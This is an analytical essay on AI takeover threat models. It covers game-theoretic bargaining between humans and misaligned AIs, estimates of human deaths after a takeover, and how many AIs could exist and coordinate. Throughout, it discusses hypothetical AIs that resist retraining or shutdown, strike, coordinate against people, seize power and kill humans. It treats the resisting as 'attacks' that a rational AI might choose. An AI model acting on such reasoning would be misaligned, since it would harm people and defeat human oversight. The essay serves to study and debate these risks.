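A cap, however, is a concession that changes who is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Goldstein places an AI's right to improve itself in the same category, along with off switches, and sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. But Fearon found that concessions of this kind lead to war only if the smallest possible one greatly changes the odds of winning. If capabilities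 grew smoothly, people and AIs might be able to agree on small steps.

The discussion so far has assumed that peace costs nothing to maintain. Powell points out that deterring an enemy forever can cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose each side in the ten-year example has to spend 5 a year guarding against the other, and the winner of a war could stop doing so. Ten years of peace would then leave 900 to divide, whereas an immediate war would leave 960, so no peaceful split could give both sides as much as they expected from fighting. Humans and AIs might face this choice if humans had to monitor AIs indefinitely and AIs had to protect themselves indefinitely against shutdown.

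When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, readers objected that neither humans nor AIs would form a united side. In the full paper, Goldstein answers that AIs need only enough collective power to compete with human states, and he describes ways they could get it, from going on strike at the companies that employ them to forming their own police forces. The objection is stronger when applied to humans. A company can shut down one of its own models without anyone else's agreement, but a preventive war against AIs that ran banks and hospitals would require many governments and companies to give up valuable systems because of a danger that might still be years away.

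### The prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* counts even that shutdown as an attack. Salib and Goldstein define a human attack as anything people do to stop a misaligned AI from pursuing its goals, including retraining it, and an AI attack as any strategy that might stop people from pursuing theirs. They assume that each attacker tries to disempower the other side permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. Each side can instead ignore the other and pursue its own projects. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to AIs and the second is the payoff to humans.

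| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

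The human motive to attack is mostly commercial. An AI company owns everything its system produces, and a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company benefits from the replacement, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

The payoffs rest on four assumptions:

- a successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used;
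- attacks destroy some of what there is to win;
- it is better to attack than to have to defend;
- two attacks destroy more than one.

Salib and Goldstein say that the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Like Goldstein's other paper, theirs concerns AIs of moderate power, and it treats humans as one player and AIs as another. They acknowledge that other games could also describe the situation.

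The order of the payoffs could easily change. A one-sided attack reduces the total from 6,000 to 5,000, so it destroys only a sixth. If it destroyed more than half, the attacker would end up with less than the 3,000 it gets from peace, and would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Each side would then want to attack only if it expected the other to attack, and Fearon thinks two parties could usually solve that problem by communicating.

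The equal division matters too. If AIs already held 5,500 of the 6,000, they would lose by attacking. People would hold only 500, so they would have much more to gain from an attack if they still had a realistic chance of winning.

Fearon described a similar problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because misplaced trust is fatal the first time. Fearon doubted that this logic had often caused wars on its own. Europe's leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other causes of war more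 dangerous.

His doubt is less reassuring in the case of AIs, because humans and AIs have had no comparable period of peace. Companies retire and retrain models all the time, which counts as an attack under Salib and Goldstein's definition if the models are misaligned. An AI that became strong enough to resist would have good reason to expect the same treatment.

If fighting began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein models this with another game, in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that holds back while the other wages total war gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Human armies often limit their wars at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous lines such as a coast, a border or the ban on using nuclear weapons.

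Many of these lines might mean nothing to AIs, which may have no civilians, cities or territory. People could hardly offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of human ones, and some of the data centres people wanted to destroy might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over. A war without limits is much more likely to kill everyone than a war over a border, so bargaining failures affect the risk of extinction as well as the risk of losing control.

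### What a deal would be worth

Besiroglu told Patel that people are too quick to infer conflict from misalignment. He said research on war shows that different values are not enough to cause a war, and that something else has to go wrong, such as a mistake about the strength of the two armies. He thought a negotiated settlement was more likely, because war would be wasteful even if AIs had a lot to gain by dominating people. In his view, if humanity were bad at communicating and coordinating with AIs, it would have an enormous incentive to improve. His examples of what can go wrong did not include shifting power, which is probably the most serious of the causes here.

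Patel granted that this was a good argument against a war in which people attacked data centres with spears and machetes, but maintained that a peaceful surrender would still be a takeover. Besiroglu replied that a peaceful transition would be much less worrying, and that people might benefit from a far larger economy and better technology. They could both be right. The bargaining model implies only that each side can do better than it would in a war, and people who would almost certainly lose a war would be better off with nearly any deal.

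In the model, there is also a limit to what people could get, because self-interested AIs won't accept less than they expect to get by fighting. If the AIs are certain to win, they expect to get everything minus what they would lose in exterminating people, so people can get at most the amount of that loss. The table shows this limit, again out of a total of 100, for several chances of an AI victory.

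| AIs' chance of winning | Most humans could get if war costs AIs 20 | Most humans could get if war costs AIs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 51 |
| 70% | 50 | 31 |
| 90% | 30 | 11 |
| 100% | 20 | 1 |

A ceiling of 1 could be far below what eight billion people need. Even at Bangladesh's population density, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, they would occupy more than 4% of the world's land. Agriculture uses another 34%, or 44% of habitable land. Better technology could reduce the land agriculture needs, but probably not quickly. An AI might lose much less by releasing pathogens, poisoning water supplies or destroying harvests than by leaving people that much land.

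People could get the AIs to concede more in a deal by making war more damaging to them. For example, people might build a system that automatically wrecked power stations and chip factories if AIs attacked. The threat would have to be credible, and the AIs would have to value what they would lose at least as much as everything people wanted to keep. Even the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage to AIs spread too widely for anyone to switch off.

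A low ceiling on what AIs would offer people would matter less if the economy grew enormously. But an AI that wanted to expand would value the Earth's resources most at the beginning, because leaving any land or energy to people then would slow down everything it built afterwards. The ceiling also depends on AIs caring nothing for people, and AIs that cared a little might offer more.

The ceiling applies to humanity as a whole, and the model doesn't cover how people would share what they got. AIs might make a deal only with those who could hurt them, such as a government with nuclear weapons or a company that owned the data centres, and offer everyone else nothing.

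*Agenda* imagines an AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather avoid the small risk of failure. The AI demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers humanity the remaining 0.1%. *Agenda* describes this deal as vastly better for people than a fight they would almost certainly lose, but also as a sign that they had already failed catastrophically at alignment. People who accepted could be richer than anyone in history but would have given up almost all influence over the future.

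People would also need the AIs to keep their word. AIs certain of victory might leave people 20 because the AIs would lose 20 in a war. If technical progress later cut that loss to 1, the AIs could demand another 19, and people would have no better option than to agree.

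## Whether people would survive once AIs held all power

After a complete takeover, people could no longer hurt the AIs, so they would have nothing to bargain with. They could die as a side effect of what the AIs did, as in Kokotajlo's example of the factories that boil the oceans. The low-payoff argument, that AIs already in control of everything would gain almost nothing by killing anyone, applies only to deliberate killing.

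In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die. He puts the chance of human extinction at 25%, meaning that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He counts it as death if AIs change someone, without consent, into an extremely different person. Copying someone's brain into a computer, or "uploading" them, also counts as death unless the person agrees or would accept it on reflection.

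### What an indifferent AI would do

Greenblatt thinks AIs with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Their factories might boil the oceans, or the AIs might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, reaches the same conclusion. An AI could use the energy in plants and animals to build faster, and would harvest it in addition to the Sun's far larger supply if doing so yielded more energy than it took. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would also leave the Earth to freeze. Soares adds that an AI would have a motive to kill people because, having built one superintelligent AI, they could build another that might threaten the first. A reader replied that the AI could prevent this with little effort by assigning several superintelligent police officers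 to every human being.

Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. Horses remain because some people enjoy having them around. On this view, people would survive only if AIs cared about them, or if someone else gave the AIs a reason to act as if they cared.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought the energy in the biosphere hardly matters, and that sparing people would set AIs back more by slowing their expansion, since they would have to keep the Earth habitable. He expected that delay to be more like a month than a year.

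Greenblatt agrees. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would pass out of reach during the delay, but the AIs would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads would take the fewest resources, perhaps about a trillionth. Preserving the Earth would take more than moving people into shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might therefore boil the oceans and house the survivors in shelters.

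Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that AIs wouldn't have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few of their resources. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

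Yudkowsky also argues that even if some AIs were too easygoing to want all the sunlight, companies would go on to build more ambitious ones, because easygoing AIs are not the most profitable kind. Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, but says that if even a few did, they would expand unless the others stopped them.

The Arnault comparison counts against the claim that the size of the universe is enough to protect people, but it doesn't show that AIs would want nothing that involves living humans. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on all sorts of aims, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So the dispute is mainly about whether AIs would care a tiny amount, and what they would do if they did.

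### Motives that might be enough

An AI might care about people for their own sake. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, could leave AIs caring about people roughly as much as people would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't give such octopuses control of the world, but wouldn't want them extinct either. Christiano thinks an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and that nobody has described a plausible AI psychology that we could be confident would include no such concern.

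The other possible motive is trade. AIs might expect to meet aliens who would give them something in return for living humans. Some of the proposed trades don't require a meeting. In acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each work out what the other wants and act on it, because each expects the other to do the same. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that had survived its own AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people just in case, since doing so would use so few of its resources.

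In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt attributed maybe 60% of his optimism to trade and 40% to intrinsic concern. One reader objected that aliens who were curious about humanity might prefer a frozen specimen to a free community, and might outbid anyone who wanted people to live as they chose. Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad as death. We have no evidence about what aliens would pay for, or whether any are within reach, so trade is a weak basis for more than half of his optimism.

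Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that would survive as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that behaving well 95% of the time does not mean an AI has 95% of human values and will set aside a decent share of the universe for people. A slight preference for humans would also interact with everything else the AI wanted. Just as people who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter them.

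They then suppose that an AI gives a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people, give them almost equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, because they don't expect AIs to care even this much.

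The supplement *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* criticises the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, on the theory that it would find people interesting. It argues that such an AI would keep people only if nothing else satisfied its curiosity better for the same resources.

Some of the futures on the list contain living people. Humans who must live for ever under the values of 2025, for example, are disempowered but not extinct. The supplement therefore makes a stronger case against expecting a good future than against expecting survival. Soares's disagreement with Greenblatt is also partly about what counts as death. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and says he can't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer".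 But he sees no plausible future in which humanity avoids something he would squarely call death.

### When a small motive fails

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might let everyone die. Greenblatt gives three reasons why, and thinks there is about a 20% chance that one of them would apply.

An impatient AI would lose more by sparing people. The loss is only a billionth of what the AI values if a month's delay hardly matters to it. An AI that discounted the future at 3% a year would lose about 0.25% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is 2.5 million times as much. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, it would lose one part in a million, and Greenblatt thinks very small motives to spare people could stop being enough above roughly that level. But as in Saklakov's model, impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, and Greenblatt expects them to be more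 willing to accept a deal from humans.

AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose that two of them double their factories every month. If one paused for a month to move people into shelters, it would then have half as many factories as its rival and may lose everything. If both paused, neither would fall behind, and each would lose less than a billionth of that. But if they couldn't make or enforce an agreement to pause, people would die even though both AIs would have preferred to spare them.

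An AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might still never act on that preference. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work, because even an easy task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks this neglect is plausible but unlikely for AIs running an enormous industrial expansion.

One reader raised a further difficulty with the idea of caring "a billionth" by asking what would happen if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That is a tiny fraction, but it is also a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that valued the Earth at less than a galaxy would likewise take the galaxy every time, however many it already had. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind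 of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it turned out to be. He added that few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

He is probably right about people, but that is evidence only about creatures that evolved to live among neighbours. An AI trained on human writing may have picked up the same restraint. An AI that only added up the value of everything in the universe would lack it, and then neither the size of the universe nor how little the AI would give up by sparing people would protect them.

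### How the estimates combine

Greenblatt first estimates the chance that the AIs' industrial expansion would kill people after a takeover. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If such a motive is enough 80% of the time, people are safe from expansion in 68% of takeovers. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive, which would usually be enough. That raises the 80% to 85% and the 68% to about 72%. After adding a little for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

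He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want people dead. Humans figure prominently in training data, so an AI might develop a strong, specific preference about them, but he thinks most AIs would drop such a preference on reflection. Someone might also threaten people to extort something from whoever cares about them.

The remaining risk is deaths from the takeover itself, including earlier failed attempts. Killing people might make victory more certain, especially for weaker AIs, or remove a threat afterwards. In other cases AIs would do better to keep human allies, and hardly anyone would die.

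| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average, counting extinction |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if they are independent, and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. This adds about 26% of humanity to the expected deaths, bringing the total to about half.

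All of this depends heavily on the first number, the 85% chance that AIs would care or be paid to care. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at only 10–15%. At 15%, people would be safe from expansion in only about 13% of takeovers.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In 2023 he thought there was a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a 33% chance that it would kill everyone, but he later lowered both figures. He became more pessimistic again after the debate about his 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In the comments, he put the chance that expansion kills most people at about 35%, and the chance that it leads to something like extinction at about 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be roughly a third. All these estimates assume that a takeover has happened. Evan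 Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic did not assume this when he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Wars between AIs

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. He thought Soares's explanation for the deaths, that an AI would kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, was possible but the least likely one. He thought people were more likely to die in a conflict between powerful AIs.

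Christiano's reasoning is the same as in the race between factories. AIs as a group gain almost nothing in the long run by finishing construction a few days sooner. But a single AI that finishes a few days before its enemy could win the war, and it might strip the land of everything useful to do so, harming people who had no part in the conflict. Christiano also expected that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for instance to carry out a threat. Other AIs might have goals that involve the Earth in particular, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

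Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the question, since he cared mainly about whether humanity would get to use the rest of the universe.

Part of the wider argument for loss of control is that AIs will coordinate well with one another. This would make a takeover more likely, but it would make the main cause of human death that Christiano describes less likely, because AIs that can make binding agreements have no need to race. Even so, a reader remarked that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

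Another objection is that any AI not yet secure in its power would find it simplest to kill nearly everyone. Leaders of human coups usually avoid mass killing because they want people to rule over, but AIs wouldn't need subjects. Greenblatt replied that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI that waited could build its power steadily. By the time it could kill everyone safely, it might no longer gain anything by doing so. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%. The objection still seems strong for weak AIs in a hurry, particularly if several of them fear that a rival will move first.

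### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An average death rate of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies in every takeover, or that everyone dies in half of them and nobody in the rest. The researcher John Clark Levin expects something closer to the second pattern, arguing in a 2026 post in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that outcomes between the extremes are improbable.

He doubts that people would wait passively while factories made the planet uninhabitable. Faced with boiling oceans, they would resist desperately, and either stop the AI before it became too strong or be exterminated as a threat. Billions would die and the rest survive only if the AI cared enough about people to spend extra resources on disempowering them without killing them all, but too little to avoid billions of deaths.

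Levin adds that societies tend to hold out against disaster until their defences fail, and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of beds. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the accidents that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that about half the passengers survive.

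The comparison is imperfect because an airliner's passengers are all in one place, while humanity is spread across several continents and many islands. Some disasters have killed a large part of a population and then stopped. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. But unlike the plague, an AI that feared human resistance would have a reason to look for survivors.

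Finally, Levin argues that AIs may not be rational enough to work out what they would lose by sparing people. When current AIs defy their users, he says, they have often lapsed into a hallucinatory or openly malicious persona. A powerful AI that did the same might kill everyone even if this greatly harmed its own interests. Greenblatt also considers irrationality, but thinks that developers' strong selection for capability would remove the more obvious kinds.

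Levin estimates a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates cover all futures, whether or not AIs take over. He says they imply that about 89% of people would die on average in a takeover.

He doesn't show the calculation, but 89% follows if the first two groups are the takeovers and the middle group loses half of humanity on average. The takeovers then have a total probability of 37%, with 29 points in which nearly everyone dies and 8 in which half of humanity dies. Counting those 8 points as 4 points of total death brings the 29 to 33, and 33 divided by 37 is 89%.

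This excludes every takeover that kills hardly anyone from the calculation. If AIs seized power almost without bloodshed in 30 of Levin's remaining 63 points, expected deaths in a takeover would be 33 divided by 67, or 49%, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree mainly about how often AIs could take power without killing many people. Levin's 29% also combines extinction with survival in a zoo, so it doesn't show which of the two he thinks is more likely.

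### Deaths that no AI intends

Even a perfect account of what AIs want would leave out some of the ways everyone could die. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort them by who, if anyone, intends to kill. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, so the term also covers disasters with a few survivors. They distinguish five cases:

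- nobody intends to kill;
- a state does;
- another institution does, such as a company;
- an individual or a small group does;
- an AI does.

A disaster that fits more than one case goes under the first one that applies. Omnicide can count as intentional even if nobody meant to kill everyone. If a government sets out to destroy an enemy's army and the war kills nearly all of humanity, that counts as intentional omnicide by a state, even if machines did all the fighting.

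Only the last case requires an AI that wants people dead. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of the first case, machines take over most jobs and many of them gain legal rights. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, pollution that doesn't harm machines increases, and food runs short. Most people starve because they have too little money and too few votes to change anything. Gradual disempowerment could therefore lead to something close to extinction without AIs ever seizing power.

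The same thing could happen under AIs that began with some goodwill. In a 2025 essay, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the blogger Raemon imagines a hopeful start in which AIs are fairly kind, defences against rogue systems work, and everyone agrees to leave the Earth alone. Raemon still expects most biological humans to die, die out or give up their humanity within 10 to 80 years, and thinks even 80 is unrealistically long.

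AIs can copy and modify themselves. If even a few of them want to grab as many resources as possible, they will have more descendants than the rest, and those descendants will tend to want the same. For a while there will be enough unused material in the solar system for everyone. Once it runs out, the Earth will be among the few places left to take, and AIs that never promised to protect it may outnumber those that did.

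Raemon accepts that superintelligent AIs might see this coming and agree on permanent safeguards, but they would have to do so while those that cared were still strong enough to enforce them. AIs might think and reproduce so fast that many generations could replace them within a year. A small motive to keep people alive could be enough at the takeover but disappear a few decades later, well within the 300 years that Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows.

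## How many AIs there could be and whether they would act together

The argument for loss of control assumes that AIs will vastly outnumber people and will coordinate better than people do. These claims are hard to separate because both depend on what counts as one AI.

### Turning computing power into workers

Researchers estimate AI populations by dividing the number of calculations a company's chips can do in a day by the number an AI needs to do one person's daily work. The result is the number of human workers the AIs could match. The number of AI instances may be much smaller, because one that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never rests does as much in a day as 30 people who each work eight hours.

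Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an early version of this calculation in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that around 2036 a company would build the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running it would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

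A reader asked what would happen if the company had spent 99% of its budget on training, leaving enough to run only about 3 million copies. Karnofsky replied that once the AI had proved so valuable, investors would probably provide at least as much money again to run it.

Karnofsky's figure for running an AI now looks high. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). A person thinks at roughly eight tokens a second. At that speed GPT-5 would need at most 5 trillion calculations a second, a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumed. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 can't do everything a remote worker can.

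### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, starts by estimating how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough to produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other software that uses the models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's central estimate was 19 trillion.

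The number of tokens in a day's human work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would match the thoughts of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million human workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

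The newest estimate is somewhat higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, which gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers at a single company. The leading companies employ only thousands. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AIs will cost about as much to run as today's models. The figure would fall to 2 million if a day of expert work took ten times as many tokens, and rise to 200 million if it took a tenth as many.

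Other companies also have large AI populations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of these ran models and the rest did research and training, as at OpenAI, Epoch AI's earlier ratio of digital workers to chips implies about 45 million workers. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and if the others did the same, the total would now be above 100 million.

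Two cruder estimates are lower. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. A chip running day and night would then do the work of six people working eight hours each, and the five companies would have the equivalent of about 18 million workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, puts the worldwide total at only 6.8 million. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI services, so it measures the work people buy, which may be far less than the chips could do.

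All these figures describe work that AIs can do. Seven million digital workers couldn't simply take over seven million jobs, because most jobs include some tasks that AIs still do badly. Very few of the workers have bodies. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, and at that rate it would pass a billion a year in about eight years.

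### From millions to a trillion

Patel expects there to eventually be trillions of digital beings. One trillion would be about 120 for every living person. The table shows how many times today's digital workforce would have to double to match the human population of about 8 billion, and then to reach a trillion.

| Starting point | Digital workers | Doublings to 8 billion | Doublings to a trillion |
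|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI | 7 million | 10.2 | 17.1 |
| Chan and colleagues' estimate for one company | 20 million | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Five companies at the end of 2025 | 45 million | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than it seems to. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is 750 times the lower end, but moving from the lower end to the upper end only reduces the number of doublings from about 21 to about 12.

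How long this would take depends mainly on where the growth comes from. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, 20 million workers would become 8 billion in five to six years and a trillion in about ten.

Adding chips alone probably couldn't sustain this growth. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly half of it for running models. At the same efficiency, an AI workforce 50,000 times as large would need around 50,000 gigawatts, more than ten times the world's average electricity output. Most of the later doublings would have to come from getting more work out of each unit of energy.

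Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or 3.7 doublings a year in efficiency. If companies spent all the savings on more copies, and chips kept multiplying as well, 20 million AI workers could become a trillion in about three years. This estimate counts some progress twice, because better chips are part of the reason costs have fallen. Companies also use much of the savings to run more capable models, and people may not want a trillion AIs.

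*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) treats demand as the main constraint on the number of AIs. Shiller expects AIs that serve as friends, secretaries and game characters to make up most of the population in a typical forecast. Their number depends on how many people there are to use them, and each person wants only so many artificial friends. The number of AIs that replace office workers or take part in simulations may have no such limit, and Shiller thinks these two uses account for most of the very high forecasts. Overall, Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude.

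By contrast, *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (2025) forecasts between 2 and 5 trillion "AI agents" by 2036. The total is this high because it includes chatbots and microservices (small programs that each do one job inside a larger system). Shiller counts only systems that show several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, the ability to learn, and the ability to act in a complex environment. A trillion AIs could therefore exist within ten years by the paper's definition but not within 25 years by Shiller's.

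Parity with humanity is much easier to reach, and the argument for loss of control requires little more. If current trends continue, AIs seem likely to match humanity within a decade or so, at least in the amount of thinking they do.

### What counts as one AI

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model as personal assistants to 100 million customers. The company could have one AI, a million or 100 million, depending on how we count. Shiller would say 100 million, because he counts AIs by the roles they fill. If one model on one cluster of chips holds conversations as a hundred virtual friends, he counts a hundred AIs. He admits that individuals are hard to tell apart when anyone can copy a system, split it into two versions or move it to other hardware.

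Kokotajlo prefers a much smaller number. Speaking to Rodriguez in September 2025, he imagined a future with one to five AI companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He said this would amount to "basically 10 minds", whose values would direct almost everything.

Both ways of counting make sense, because the number of workers determines how much AIs can build, write or guard, while the number of separate sets of goals determines how many parties would have to agree before AIs could act together. If ten minds each controlled a million bodies, there would be 10 million workers, but only ten parties would have to agree.

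This matters because the argument compares AIs with subject peoples who overthrew a small ruling class. Those peoples outnumbered their rulers but found it hard to organise. If Kokotajlo is right, the AIs would have little trouble organising, but their victory would look more like a military coup or a conquest than a popular revolt. If each copy is an individual with its own aims, the comparison is closer, but the argument then needs an explanation of why billions of individuals would take the same side.

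Copies of a model may not share all their goals, either. One copy may work for a landlord and another for the tenant, with different instructions and memories. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two AIs would be exactly the same agent only if they had the same underlying model, compression, surrounding software and instructions. Few working AIs meet all four conditions. Whether copies count as one mind therefore depends on whether their goals come mostly from their shared training or from their instructions, which often differ. Misaligned goals would probably come from training, so copies that pursued such goals might have more in common than copies that followed their instructions.

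### Why AIs might act together

Karnofsky's calculation was part of an argument that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if they were no more capable than people. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would coordinate, and suggested they could do so through something as simple as email. He also thought competition between companies and governments would offer little protection. Each might use its own AIs to keep the others in check, but if the AIs had more in common with one another than with their owners, the total number of AIs would matter more than who owned them.

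A reader asked Karnofsky why we should expect AIs to have so much in common. He replied that there was no clear answer, but that this seemed reasonably likely if developers built them all in very similar ways.

Patel gives more specific reasons, shared copies and low transaction costs. Transaction costs are the time and money spent finding partners, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. A company has to interview strangers before it can trust them, while an AI that needs a partner can start another instance of itself. Copies can also exchange long documents in seconds. Because they tend to reason alike, each can often predict what the others will do without asking.

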